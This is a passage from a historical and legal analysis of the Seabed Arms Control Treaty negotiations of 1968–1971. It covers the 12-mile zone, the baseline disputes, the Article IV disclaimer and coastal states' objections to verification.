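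The wish to control the forum is the explanation with the best documentary support. Katzenbach in 1968, and Keeny, Halperin and Smith in 1969, all worried about what would happen if the United Nations majority took control of the question. But they were writing to persuade. Katzenbach was trying to win over a reluctant Defense Department, and the threat of a worse outcome in New York was the argument most likely to work. The memoranda are therefore better evidence of what officials expected their colleagues to fear than of what the Seabed Committee was about to adopt, since the United States, Britain and their allies were also members and the Assembly had so far moved by compromise on this subject.

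Control of the negotiations mattered so much to the United States because it wanted to protect its submarine surveillance. The Defense Department had rejected demilitarisation on these grounds in 1966, before there was a choice of forum. Many states in New York favoured a ban broad enough to cover listening devices, whereas in Geneva the United States was a co-chairman and no text could go forward without its agreement. Nitze wrote to Rusk that the Defense Department could not recommend signing any treaty that might degrade a certain "defensive system" on the seabed. The government has withheld the system's name, but SOSUS or something like it is the obvious candidate.

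The same letter shows that sending the weapons question to Geneva could not fully solve the navy's problem. Nitze thought the system would be at risk if any state or international organisation controlled the seabed where it lay, "no matter how limited the purpose of that control". Even an agency that only licensed mining would have worried him. The Defense Department therefore also had a military interest in the resource talks. It wanted the narrowest possible continental shelf and the weakest possible regime beyond it.

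Soviet motives are much harder to establish. The American papers record what Soviet diplomats did and how American officials interpreted it. Smith thought the demand for complete demilitarisation was good propaganda, and that the Soviet Union needed the reference in the August preamble to save face. He may have been right, but the demand also suited Soviet interests if the Soviet Union meant it. By Nitze's own account the United States had better access to the deep ocean. It also had listening devices there, so it would have given up more under a total ban. Mendelevich's stated fear of a double standard and his government's abstention in December are consistent with either propaganda or a sincere demand.

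These papers also do not explain why Moscow preferred Geneva, where it could block a text just as Washington could, while campaigning in New York, where its proposal was more popular. It may have wanted to win approval in New York while keeping control in Geneva. It may have wanted a treaty all along and used the broad proposal as an opening bid. Settling this would require the Soviet government's records of its decisions in June 1968 and August 1969, for which American guesses are a poor substitute.

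## Which law-of-the-sea disputes entered the arms talks anyway?

Every draft of the seabed treaty exempted a strip of seabed along the coast, so the negotiators had to agree on the strip's width and the baseline from which to measure it. The law of the sea had settled neither. Governments had twice failed to agree on the width of the territorial sea, and they disagreed about the baseline wherever a state claimed a whole bay or sea as its own. The negotiators could have chosen a width and a baseline for the arms treaty alone, but their governments were arguing about the same two questions in other talks, and officials in Washington feared that other countries would use anything the United States accepted in Geneva against it in those talks.

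### Why did the Pentagon want three miles?

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency first proposed a 12-mile limit. When senior officials discussed the proposal in May 1968, Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not think differences over the territorial sea should decide the matter. He called countries that favoured a 3-mile limit "a disappearing breed", according to the State Department's record. The United States was one of them, while the Soviet Union claimed 12 miles. A May 1970 news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, put most countries' claims between 3 and 12 miles, but nine Latin American countries claimed 200 and Guinea claimed 130.

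In April 1969 the Joint Chiefs of Staff were still insisting on a 3-mile limit because of straits. Foreign ships have only a right of "innocent passage" through a territorial sea, submarines must travel on the surface, and aircraft have no right to fly overhead. If the states on both shores of a strait claim 3 miles, any strait more than 6 miles wide still has a channel of high seas down the middle, which warships, submarines and aircraft can use freely. If they claim 12 miles, the strait must be more than 24 miles wide. Gibraltar is just under 8 nautical miles across at its narrowest, so it would lose its channel. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later estimated that 12-mile territorial seas would overlap more than 100 international straits.

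The United States was willing to accept a 12-mile territorial sea in return for support for free passage through and over straits. According to a State Department paper of October 1969, it set this condition after the Soviet Union asked it and many other governments, in the summer of 1967, about holding a new conference to agree on that width. By July 1968 American and Soviet negotiators had provisionally agreed on two draft articles for a new convention, which the State Department's *Oceans Policy* summarises. The two governments were therefore cooperating on the territorial sea while they competed over seabed weapons.

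Ware (1969), in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*, sent the Joint Chiefs' reasoning to Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird. The Chiefs argued that discussing 12 miles in an arms treaty would imply recognition of 12-mile territorial seas before the United States had secured passage through straits. They admitted that 3 miles would be "extremely difficult to negotiate" but said it would test whether the Soviet Union really wanted a treaty. The Chiefs did not want a treaty themselves, so a Soviet refusal would have done them little harm. Ware advised that Laird would probably win support for 3 miles as an opening position if he showed he was willing to reconsider once the territorial sea was settled.

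The American draft of 22 May 1969 proposed a 3-mile limit. Adrian Fisher, who presented it in Geneva, gave several reasons for this limit, none of which concerned straits (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting*, 1969). He said it would put roughly 2 million more square miles of seabed under the ban than a 12-mile limit would. That is only about 1.5 per cent of the ocean floor, but he thought governments would be most tempted to put weapons there because it was close to shore.

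Fisher also pointed to a gap that a 12-mile exemption would create. If a country had a 3-mile territorial sea, the seabed between 3 and 12 miles out would lie under the high seas but be exempt from the ban. A foreign power could then put missiles 4 miles from that country's beaches without breaking the treaty. Several delegations had already raised this flaw.

His claim that 3 miles avoided the question of national jurisdiction is less convincing. He reasoned that no country claimed a narrower territorial sea, so the ban would begin at or inside the edge of every country's territorial waters. But 3 miles was also the American position in the dispute. For a country claiming 12 miles, the ban would have applied to 9 miles of seabed that it regarded as its own territory.

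### The State Department's answer

On 1 July 1969 Laird asked for a formal review of how the ocean negotiations affected one another. Osgood advised Henry Kissinger on the request in *Memorandum From Robert Osgood of the National Security Council Staff*. He agreed with Laird that conceding 12 miles in the arms treaty would undermine the 3-mile position, which he called "our bargaining lever" on straits. But he thought the conflict was "more tactical than substantive", because the departments wanted the same outcome and only needed to coordinate their positions. Kissinger gave the problem to a committee of under secretaries.

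On 19 August, the Soviet Union made its offer of a narrower ban conditional on American acceptance of a 12-mile zone, according to the State Department's *Telegram 154165 From the Department of State to the Mission* (1969). The United States now had to either accept 12 miles or risk losing the narrow ban it had been asking for.

Smith told Secretary of State William Rogers on 3 September that the 3-mile zone appeared to be "non-negotiable" and that most of the allies strongly preferred 12 miles. He answered the Pentagon by saying that the zone served "a special arms control purpose" and that both sides' drafts contained sweeping disclaimers. In May the State Department had used much the same argument to defend 3 miles, instructing its diplomats to explain that the boundary would be "for purpose of this treaty only". That argument, if true, applied equally to a 12-mile boundary.

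Stevenson, the State Department's Legal Adviser, told Rogers in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State* that accepting a 12-mile exemption from the arms treaty would not oblige the United States to recognise territorial seas wider than 3 miles. The United States held that customary law could not sanction a wider territorial sea as long as the states most concerned refused to accept one. It had already accepted a 12-mile fishing zone and the 12-mile contiguous zone for customs and similar policing without giving up that position, and the treaty exemption would be one more 12-mile zone with a limited purpose. Stevenson attached the condition that the United States and the other maritime nations should reaffirm their position on the territorial sea.

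His other reasons were political. Britain, Japan, France and West Germany also claimed 3 miles and had interests similar to America's, but they were willing to accept 12 in the arms treaty, so an American refusal would look unreasonable or like an attempt to wreck the treaty. Countries that wanted the treaty would probably not become more willing to support free passage through straits if they concluded that Washington was making the treaty conditional on that support. An open quarrel with the Soviet Union in Geneva might also damage the two countries' joint work on the law of the sea.

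Stevenson also wanted to keep all the American ocean negotiations separate, including those on the seabed boundary and a fishing dispute with Chile, Ecuador and Peru. He wrote that combining them in "one big conference" would "dissipate our bargaining strengths". He thought progress in each forum would help to keep them separate. The Pentagon, by contrast, wanted to hold back a concession in Geneva until it got what it wanted on straits.

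The State Department's view prevailed within days. On 11 September the department sent the NATO allies a new draft that accepted 12 miles and was worded to protect American aims in the law-of-the-sea talks.

Later events mostly support Stevenson. Laird endorsed the Joint Chiefs' view, quoted by the State Department, that wider territorial seas without free transit would "severely erode the strategic position of the United States". According to the GAO's account of the law-of-the-sea negotiations, the United States still offered to accept a 12-mile territorial sea as part of a package that included passage through, under and over straits. So the concession in Geneva did not stop Washington from later asking for passage in return for accepting a 12-mile limit. The concession may still have weakened the American bargaining position a little, as Osgood expected, but there is no good way to measure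 that.

### Historic waters and the baseline

A twelve-mile limit is of little use until governments agree where to measure it from. The 1958 Convention on the Territorial Sea and the Contiguous Zone lets a state measure from the low-water line, or from straight lines drawn between points on a deeply indented coast or across the mouth of a bay. Waters on the landward side of this baseline are internal waters, which are as much a part of the state as its lakes. The convention normally limits the line across a bay to 24 miles, but it exempts "historic" bays without defining them. States base their claims to such waters on long use and the acceptance of other states, but other governments often dispute these claims.

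The Soviet Union treated the White Sea as internal waters, although its mouth is far wider than 24 miles. The Joint Chiefs also feared that the Soviet reading of the law would allow Moscow to use the seabed of the Sea of Okhotsk, on the country's Pacific side, for weapons. That sea covers about 600,000 square miles, nearly a third of the area that Fisher said lay between a 3-mile limit and a 12-mile one worldwide.

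American officials had expected this dispute. In May 1968 Nitze reminded his colleagues that they disagreed with the Soviets about baselines, and Rusk asked whether the treaty should use the rules in the existing conventions or only the low-water mark. A year later the Americans still had no answer, and Fisher's draft left the baseline paragraph blank. He told the Geneva committee that the United States would accept the 1958 rules if governments could agree on how to apply them to the "marginal seas" that some states claimed as internal waters.

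In the telegram of 11 September, the State Department complained that the Soviets had "not been forthcoming" on historic waters. It believed that under their wording the Soviets would treat extensive waters along almost their entire coast as internal, and so exempt from both the ban and verification. The Americans now proposed the low-water line as the only baseline, so that every party would have the same obligations. That line follows the actual bends of the coast, and the Joint Chiefs had called this method of measurement "most advantageous to the United States".

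The joint draft of 7 October measured the zone by the baseline rules of the 1958 convention "and international law", not from the low-water line. This was close to what Fisher had offered in May, but without the agreed interpretation he had asked for. James Leonard and Alexei Roshchin, the American and Soviet co-chairmen, explained the draft that day without mentioning historic waters. According to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1969), Leonard said an arms agreement could not be used to solve complex questions of the law of the sea. It had to rest on existing law, he argued, or the committee would get bogged down in questions of jurisdiction and resources.

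This was a reasonable way to get a treaty, but it did not settle the baseline dispute. The two governments had originally disagreed about the 1958 rules, which exempted historic bays without defining them. The Soviet Union could still claim that exemption for the White Sea, and the United States could still reject the claim. If the Americans ever found a weapon on the seabed there, the two governments would first argue about the baseline.

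### How Articles I and II settled the width

The co-chairmen took the treaty zone's 12-mile width from the 1958 convention's limit on the contiguous zone. Washington had already accepted that limit, so it could describe the treaty's figure as a contiguous-zone measure unrelated to sovereignty. For Moscow, 12 miles was the width of its own territorial sea. Roshchin mentioned the convention in Geneva but also pointed out that nearly all coastal states had territorial waters within 12 miles.

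The October draft called the exempt strip the contiguous zone. The revised text that Roshchin gave Leonard on 13 April 1970, printed in the State Department's *Telegram 1145 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, called it a "seabed zone". That term had no meaning outside the treaty, so states that disliked the rules on contiguous zones may have found it easier to accept. But Article II still defined the seabed zone using the 1958 convention, making its outer limit "coterminous with the twelve-mile outer limit" of the contiguous zone in Part II of the convention. The final treaty, reproduced on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's website as *Seabed Treaty* (1971), kept this wording.

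The revised text also closed the gap that Fisher had warned about. In September the Americans had proposed a new second paragraph for Article I to deal with it, but the October draft did not contain one. Until the negotiators added it, the seabed between a 3-mile territorial sea and the 12-mile line was open to anyone's weapons. The final Article I has these two rules:

- Paragraph 1 bans nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction and their launching and storage facilities from the seabed beyond the outer limit of the seabed zone.
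- Paragraph 2 extends the ban into the seabed zone, with two exceptions. It does not apply there to the coastal state, or to the seabed beneath the coastal state's territorial waters.

The second exception preserved an option that the Joint Chiefs wanted. They had opposed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's proposal for a ban reaching up to other countries' coasts, because the United States might one day want to put weapons near an ally's shore. The diplomats' instructions in May 1969 allowed them to confirm, if another government asked, that the American draft did not ban weapons in a NATO member's territorial waters if that member consented. The final treaty keeps this exception, but only for territorial waters within the 12-mile zone.

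Paragraph 2 also made the concession on width smaller than it looked in May. With a plain 12-mile exemption, the United States would have lost the ban on all 2 million square miles Fisher mentioned. Under the final text, only the coastal state may put weapons on the part of that seabed outside territorial waters.

### Who may place a nuclear mine?

Suppose two coastal states are parties to the treaty and nobody disputes their baselines. One claims a 3-mile territorial sea and the other claims 200 miles. Someone wants to anchor a nuclear mine to the seabed off one of their coasts. Leonard confirmed in Geneva that the ban covers anchored nuclear mines, although it does not cover a submarine resting on the bottom.

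More than 12 miles from the baseline, paragraph 1 bans the mine for every party, whatever the coastal state claims. Within 12 miles, the coastal state is exempt. Paragraph 2 bans the mine for any other party unless the mine would lie beneath the coastal state's territorial waters. In that case the treaty does not forbid it, but the other party needs the coastal state's consent because the coastal state is sovereign there.

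| Territorial sea claimed | Place of the mine | May the coastal state put it there? | May another party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 miles | 2 miles out: in the seabed zone, under territorial waters | Yes | Only with the coastal state's consent |
| 3 miles | 8 miles out: in the seabed zone, beyond territorial waters | Yes | No, even with consent |
| 200 miles | 50 miles out: beyond the seabed zone | No | No, even with consent |

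"Yes" here means only that the Seabed Arms Control Treaty does not forbid the mine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most countries from having nuclear weapons, and Article IX of the seabed treaty leaves agreements on nuclear-free zones in force.

A state that claims territorial waters out to 200 miles gives up the right to put nuclear weapons on the seabed 50 miles from shore, even though it considers that seabed its own territory. The exception for territorial waters does not apply there because it covers only the 12-mile zone. Article IV, the disclaimer clause, still protects the state's claim.

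A state may put its own weapons on the seabed out to 12 miles and no further, whether it claims 3 miles of territorial waters or 200. The size of its claim does affect what it can allow an ally to do. A state claiming 200 miles may invite a foreign power to place a mine 8 miles out, because the seabed there lies beneath its territorial waters as it defines them, but a state claiming 3 miles may not. The treaty is therefore a little more permissive towards the allies of states with wide claims, which is odd for an agreement meant to leave such claims alone.

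The ban is also harder to enforce through the treaty 8 miles off the state with a 3-mile territorial sea than it is further out, because Article III gives parties a right to verify each other's activities only beyond the seabed zone. Foreign ships may still sail over that water and look, because it is high seas, but they would do so under the ordinary freedom of navigation.

The example assumes that everyone accepts the coastal state's claim, but in 1971 other states often did not. Suppose that an ally claiming 12 miles invited the United States to place a mine 8 miles from its coast. The treaty would allow the mine under the ally's claim, because it would lie beneath territorial waters, but would forbid it under the American position that the territorial sea ended at 3 miles. The treaty does not define "territorial waters", and Article IV prevents either government from citing the treaty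 to support its own definition. An American government that kept to its own legal position would have had to decline.

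## What do the treaty's disclaimer clauses say, and how do they work?

Article IV of the Seabed Arms Control Treaty forbids interpreting the treaty as "supporting or prejudicing" a party's position on the law of the sea, and it lists the disputes this covers. In effect, it stops governments from using each other's signatures as evidence of their positions on the law of the sea, and it leaves the disputes open. A government could accept a 12-mile boundary for the weapons ban and still argue for 3 miles, or 200, for other purposes. The United States borrowed the idea from the Antarctic Treaty of 1959.

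### The disputes behind the phrases

The clause protects a state's "position", meaning its view of the law, whether or not that view is correct. The table compares the final wording, from NTI's website, with the shorter clause in the joint draft of October 1969.

| Words in Article IV | In the October 1969 draft? | Dispute left open |
|---|---|---|
| "existing international conventions", including the 1958 one on the territorial sea | No | Whether the 1958 rules apply to states that never ratified them |
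| "rights or claims which such State Party may assert" | Yes | How far a party's own waters and seabed extend |
| "recognition or non-recognition" of another state's rights or claims | Yes | Whether other governments must respect those claims |
| "waters off its coasts" | Yes | Who controls fishing and passage near the shore, and which seas are internal waters |
| "territorial seas and contiguous zones" | No | How wide these two zones are |
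| "the sea-bed and the ocean floor" | Yes | Who may own or mine the deep seabed |
| "continental shelves" | No | Where the shelf ends, and what foreign states may do on it |

Article IV had to mention existing conventions because Article II takes the 12-mile limit and the baseline rules from the 1958 Convention on the Territorial Sea and the Contiguous Zone. France's delegate had argued in 1967 that the convention's limit on the contiguous zone also ruled out any wider territorial sea. Without the reference, a state claiming 200 miles might have been told that it had accepted the French argument by signing a treaty about nuclear weapons. Article IV lets such a state use the 1958 rules to measure the treaty's seabed zone and reject them for every other purpose.

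The phrase "rights or claims" is also useful because using either word alone would have favored one side. The Soviet Union thought it had a right to treat the White Sea as internal waters, while the United States thought it had only a claim. The words on recognition and non-recognition equally protect the government that makes a claim and the one that objects to it.

The phrase about continental shelves covers coastal states' rights over the shelf as well as its outer limit. Canada had told the negotiators that it could not accept foreign military activity on its shelf. The Soviet delegate Mendelevich had argued in 1968 that the 1958 rules gave coastal states rights only over the shelf's resources. If he was right, a foreign navy could put a listening device there without the coastal state's permission. The treaty does not ban such devices, and Article IV prevents either side from citing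 the treaty to support its position on whether the coastal state may object to them.

The clause is also neutral about Malta's proposal to make the seabed the common heritage of mankind. The treaty's preamble recognises "the common interest of mankind" in exploring and using the seabed for peaceful purposes, but the clause's phrase "nothing in this Treaty" covers the preamble too, so a supporter of the common heritage could not cite the preamble against a government that claimed part of the ocean floor. The clause also protected a government that denied that anyone could own the deep seabed, because that view is a form of non-recognition.

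### The Antarctic model

In telegraphed instructions of 13 May 1969, the State Department told American diplomats that the idea for the disclaimer in the US draft came from a "similar provision of Antarctic Treaty". The disclaimer was meant to keep the treaty from having any legal effect on other questions about the sea, such as the width of the territorial sea or the right to exploit seabed resources. The telegram does not give the article number. Article VI of the Antarctic Treaty preserves states' rights on the high seas, but the language about recognition and non-recognition comes from Article IV, which concerns claims to land.

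In 1959, seven states had claims to parts of Antarctica, and those of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised none, but reserved the right to make their own. All nine states wanted to keep the continent free of military bases and weapons tests. The first paragraph of Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty made this possible, and it works much like the later seabed clause. Joining the treaty does not mean giving up a claim or recognising another state's.

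The second paragraph of the Antarctic Treaty's disclaimer clause has no counterpart in the seabed treaty. It provides that nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force, such as running a base for fifty years, can support or weaken a claim to sovereignty. It also forbids any "new claim, or enlargement of an existing claim".

The seabed clause protects whatever rights or claims a party "may assert", including ones it has not yet made. The United States, a party to the treaty, used this freedom in 1976 when it claimed control of fishing out to 200 miles. A freeze on new claims, like the one in the Antarctic Treaty, would have forbidden this.

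The American instructions do not discuss a freeze, but Washington had good reason not to want one. A ban on new claims would itself have significantly changed the law of the sea. It would also have blocked the American and Soviet plan for a new convention with 12-mile territorial seas, since under that plan every country then claiming 3 miles would have had to enlarge its claim. The Antarctic claimants had less to lose from a freeze because they had already drawn their boundaries, whereas coastal states were still extending theirs.

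### How Argentina changed the clause

The American draft put the disclaimer in Article II, next to the rules for measuring the boundary. The new Soviet draft of August 1969 also had one. The joint draft that the co-chairmen presented on 7 October kept the clause in Article II. Roshchin and Leonard each gave the clause only a short paragraph in their speeches, according to the record of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament.

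The Seabed Committee held five extra meetings in New York between 11 and 20 November to discuss the draft. The UN General Assembly's *Addendum to the Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses* (1970) reports that the American and Soviet delegates both said the disclaimer would protect every party's position on the extent of territorial waters and the definition of the continental shelf. At that stage, the clause referred only to waters off a state's coasts and to the seabed, and did not yet mention territorial waters or the continental shelf.

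Some delegations told the committee that the disclaimer was insufficient. They thought the reference to the 1958 convention was unnecessary, since most countries had never joined it. Jozef Goldblat explained the objections more fully in the 1970 yearbook of SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm. Critics saw no connection between the contiguous zone, which is a zone of water, and weapons on the seabed. They asked what would happen to the arms treaty if the convention expired or governments amended it. Latin American countries with wide claims suspected an attempt to shrink their territorial seas, and feared that other states would invoke the convention against them although they had never accepted it.

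Argentina proposed a solution at that autumn's General Assembly. The treaty would define its own "sea-bed zone" and mention the 1958 convention only as a way of measuring it. The disclaimer would be longer and have its own article, to make clear that the reference to the convention was incidental. SIPRI reports that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted this with a few editorial changes.

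The draft that Roshchin gave Leonard on 13 April 1970, which the State Department has published, already has the final wording of Article IV, apart from punctuation. The negotiators went on changing other articles until September. Article IV now names the 1958 convention, territorial seas, contiguous zones and continental shelves. The words on territorial seas and the added reference to continental shelves put into the treaty what the two sponsors had told the Seabed Committee in November.

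The separate article probably made little legal difference, because the October clause already applied to the whole treaty. But it was easier for a government to defend at home, because a minister who had to explain why the treaty mentioned a convention the country had rejected could point to an article on that issue.

Goldblat thought the compromise was inconsistent. If the drafters wanted to keep the arms treaty separate from the law of the sea, they did not need the 1958 convention and could have written a simple formula stating the zone's width and how to measure it. He also wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union had never disagreed about measurement, but American papers that were then secret record their dispute over historic waters. Borrowing the 1958 rules and adding a disclaimer let both countries sign without settling that dispute, which a new formula would have forced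 them to do.

### What could a signature prove?

No world legislature sets the width of the territorial sea, so governments and courts look for the law partly in what states do, sign and let others do without objecting. If a state signs a treaty for one purpose, others may use its signature against it in another dispute.

The seabed treaty exempts a 12-mile coastal belt and refers to the coastal state's "territorial waters" within it. Without a disclaimer, a country claiming 12 miles of territorial waters could have said that the United States had recognised its claim by signing.

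A government can also lose a legal argument through acquiescence, by staying silent when it might have been expected to protest. In 1951 the International Court of Justice upheld Norway's method of drawing straight baselines along its coast, partly because Britain had long failed to object. A state claiming 200 miles faced a similar risk if it signed a treaty that let foreign governments observe its activities on the seabed 50 miles from its shore. Other states could later have argued that it had accepted their right to be there.

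Signatures can also count as state practice, which becomes customary law when enough states act the same way and believe the law requires it. Dozens of signatures on a treaty with a 12-mile boundary could have been cited as evidence that 12 miles had become the general rule. That would have undermined Stevenson's argument that custom could not allow more than 3 miles while the states most concerned refused to accept a wider limit.

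Article IV guards against claims of recognition, acquiescence and practice in the same way. To prove any of these from the treaty, a government would have to show what another state meant by signing it. Under Article IV, every party agrees that signing had no such meaning, so a party that cited the treaty as evidence for its maritime claims would be breaking its own commitment.

The risk in court may have been small even without the clause. Stevenson told Rogers that the International Court had recently supported his view of custom. He did not name the case but must have meant the February 1969 judgment on the North Sea continental shelf. West Germany had signed but not ratified the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that, through its public statements and conduct, it had nonetheless accepted the convention's rule for dividing the shelf. The judges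 disagreed and said that only very definite and consistent conduct could have bound West Germany in this way.

Few maritime disputes reach a court. Governments mostly argue about them in diplomatic notes and at conferences, where even a weak legal argument can be useful. A disclaimer gives diplomats a short answer to such arguments. It also makes a treaty easier for a cautious foreign ministry to approve, which may have been its main value in 1969.

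Stevenson does not mention the disclaimer in his memorandum, although Smith cited it as a reason to accept 12 miles. Stevenson wanted the maritime nations to restate their position. This was more cautious, because a state that keeps repeating its position does not depend on a single clause to preserve it.

### Does the disclaimer cancel the ban?

In SIPRI's account, Goldblat objected that the disclaimer in Article IV is so sweeping that, if taken literally, it "may contradict the very sense of the treaty". A disarmament treaty has to restrict something that states were previously free to do, but Article IV appears to protect every right they might assert.

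A party might claim full sovereignty over the seabed out to 200 miles, including the right to put nuclear weapons on it. Article I forbids it to place a nuclear mine 50 miles from shore, but the party might reply that its right to do so is one of the "rights or claims" that nothing in the treaty may prejudice. If this argument worked, any state could escape the ban by claiming the seabed where it wanted to put the weapon.

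The reply fails because owning a place doesn't make the owner free to do anything there. A landowner who promises a neighbour not to build a tower still owns the land. In the same way, the party keeps its claim to the seabed and gives up one use of it. Leonard had told the Geneva committee in October 1969 that the draft left existing rights alone except where the parties accepted the treaty's new prohibitions. At the first review conference in 1977, the parties similarly agreed that verification did not limit any rights consistent with their obligations under the treaty.

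Goldblat was right about the drafting, though. A few words at the start of Article IV, such as "except as provided in Article I", would have removed the problem. Without them, a reader has to infer the exception from the treaty's purpose, and a government acting in bad faith could quote Article IV as if the exception did not exist.

### Conduct, outsiders and the number twelve

Article IV covers what is in the treaty but does not mention what states do afterwards. The Antarctic Treaty's clause covers both. If a party with a 200-mile claim let foreign ships inspect the seabed 50 miles off its coast for twenty years, others might cite this as acquiescence. The party could answer that it allowed the inspections only because the treaty required them, so the disclaimer should cover them too. This is a good answer, but a clause like the Antarctic Treaty's would have made it unnecessary.

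States outside the treaty are in a weaker position because the clause protects the position of "any State Party". A country that refuses to sign cannot invoke it, though the treaty also cannot oblige that country to treat other states' signatures as neutral. If such a country cited the American signature as support for a 12-mile territorial sea, the United States could still point to Article IV as proof of what it had meant. An outside state with a 200-mile claim has no such text to rely on if the parties begin to treat 12 miles as normal, so it has to protest in the usual way.

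The clause does not settle disputes even where the reach of the ban depends on them, as it does with the White Sea baseline.

A disclaimer also cannot stop people from getting used to the 12-mile figure. Even Smith, who defended the 12-mile zone as a special arms control measure, noted that both superpowers wanted a territorial sea of the same width, and any delegate in Geneva could make the same connection. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention did set the maximum width of the territorial sea at 12 miles. The arms treaty probably contributed little to this, because the superpowers had been working towards that figure since before the Geneva seabed talks began.

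Some governments treated the 12-mile figure as specific to the treaty. According to SIPRI, Italy accepted 12 miles for a ban on weapons of mass destruction, but said it would want the boundary at a depth of 200 metres if the ban covered conventional weapons. Its acceptance of 12 miles in one case therefore did not show what it would accept in another.

### Safeguards elsewhere in the treaty

Article IV did not satisfy coastal states that worried about foreign inspectors on their continental shelves. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Preventing an arms race on the sea-bed* (1975) lists rights over the shelf and participation in verification among the points on which states asked for stronger wording. A disclaimer could not meet these concerns because it preserves a government's view that it has certain rights without requiring inspectors to respect them.

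Article III, paragraph 6 requires parties that carry out verification to show "due regard" for rights recognised under international law, including the freedoms of the high seas and coastal states' rights to explore and exploit their shelves. The draft of April 1970 had referred to a coastal state's "sovereign or exclusive rights" over the shelf's natural resources. The final paragraph leaves out those adjectives and includes the freedoms of the high seas, which the draft had put in the article's opening paragraph. It doesn't say how far the shelf extends, and Article IV still applies to that question.

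Article IX protects obligations under agreements that create nuclear-free zones, so unlike a disclaimer, it is not neutral. A state that has promised to keep nuclear weapons out of its territory cannot use the seabed treaty's 12-mile exemption to go back on that promise.

The sponsors gave one further assurance only in debate. Mongolia pointed out that the treaty would permit installations for testing nuclear weapons inside the 12-mile zone, although the Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids underwater nuclear tests, including those in territorial waters. The United States and the Soviet Union replied that the seabed treaty would not affect obligations under other arms control treaties. States that had joined the test ban were bound by it anyway, so the reply mainly removed a possible excuse for testing in the zone.

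### The matching words in the 1970 Declaration

According to FAS, the General Assembly approved the arms treaty on 7 December 1970. Ten days later it adopted the declaration on resources that had come out of the New York talks. The declaration also contains a disclaimer, which protects the disarmament talks. Paragraph 8 of the UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) reserves the seabed beyond national jurisdiction exclusively for peaceful purposes, "without prejudice to any measures which have been or may be ..." in disarmament negotiations and which "may be applicable to a broader area".

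The words "broader area" appear because the two texts cover different parts of the seabed. The Declaration applies only beyond national jurisdiction, and according to its preamble, the limits of that area had yet to be determined. The weapons ban begins 12 miles from shore, so it covers large areas of continental shelf where coastal states hold the resource rights. Without the reservation, a government could have argued that the Assembly wanted military limits only in the deep ocean. Mendelevich had worried about this in 1968, and the resolution adopted that December contained a similar phrase about limits.

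The words "have been" cover the treaty that the Assembly had just approved, and "may be" covers any later one. A later treaty was still under discussion. SIPRI noted that in August 1970, while the Seabed Committee was working on the Declaration, the Soviet Union revived its proposal to ban all military use of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The Declaration does not define "peaceful purposes" but calls for "one or more international agreements" to put the principle into effect. The United States could read this as confirmation that any limit on military activity needed a separate treaty, as it had argued since 1968, while states that wanted complete demilitarisation could read it as a promise that further limits would follow the nuclear ban.

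Article IV protects each government's legal position, while the reservation in paragraph 8 of the Declaration protects agreements made in another forum. The Declaration has no general clause protecting states' positions on maritime claims, and could hardly have had one, because its purpose was to set principles about who may claim the seabed. It does protect some specific things. Under paragraph 13, which mattered to every navy, nothing in the Declaration affects the legal status of the water above the deep seabed or of the air above that water.

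The arms treaty left out the Antarctic rule that a state's activities cannot be the basis for a claim to territory. Paragraph 10 of the Declaration comes closest to that rule. It encourages scientific research on the deep seabed and adds that no such activity "shall form the legal basis for any claims" to the area or its resources. A state could therefore survey the ocean floor for decades without gaining title to it, just as running a base in Antarctica would not give it title there. The Antarctic rule binds the parties to a treaty, but the Declaration was a General Assembly resolution and therefore only a recommendation.

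## Why did some coastal states object despite the disclaimers?

Article IV protects a state's maritime claims but does not keep foreign ships away from its coast. Article III lets every party check what other parties are doing on the seabed beyond the 12-mile zone, and much of that seabed is a third country's continental shelf. Canada, India and others feared that foreign navies would treat a right to verify as a right to work on their shelves. They also feared that governments would read a ban on nuclear weapons as permission to put anything else there.

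### Inspectors on the shelf

Canada had more at stake than most because its shelf was the second largest in the world, after the Soviet Union's, and equal to about forty per cent of the country's land area. The joint draft of 7 October 1969 gave parties a "right to verify" without saying what verification involved. At the Geneva committee's next meeting, the Canadian delegate, Ignatieff, said that some of the possible meanings were "not very reassuring".

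The phrase could cover anything from watching a site from a passing ship to sending divers down to open a container. The draft also gave the coastal state no role. If the Americans suspected a Soviet installation 50 miles off Nova Scotia, they would consult the Soviets, and Canada would have no part in it. Italy's delegate, Caracciolo, said that states with very long coastlines had legitimate concerns about unjustified inspections on their shelves.

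Leonard, the American co-chairman, replied that extracting minerals takes men and equipment on a large scale. He said no "ghost ship in the night" could do it in an hour or two, and a coastal state could challenge any inspectors who tried. This is persuasive about mining but less so about surveying, since a ship can map a shelf without heavy equipment. Leonard also objected that special procedures to involve the coastal state would infringe the free use of the high seas and have "adverse security implications". A navy that had to notify Canada before inspecting the Canadian shelf would probably soon face demands for notice of its other visits.

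### Does a partial ban permit the rest?

Canada worried about what the ban left out. It had urged from the outset that the ban extend into areas under national jurisdiction, so it did not object to keeping nuclear weapons off its continental shelf. Sweden's delegate, Edelstam, warned the Geneva committee that governments might read a partial treaty as legitimising whatever it did not forbid. The fear was realistic because governments often argue that a state may do anything international law does not prohibit, and a treaty that lists only a few prohibitions makes it easier to argue that everything else is allowed.

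The treaty's list of banned weapons was short, and it was unclear what the list included. Lord Chalfont of Britain pointed out that some people might count a conventional mine as a weapon of mass destruction if it could sink a ship and drown a thousand people. India wanted the treaty to cover every weapon, base and military structure that could threaten a coastal state.

The disclaimer only partly answered this concern, because it protected the American view of the shelf as much as Canada's. Canada would keep its legal argument, but foreign ships would gain a treaty right to observe the shelf.

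### Countries without the means to look

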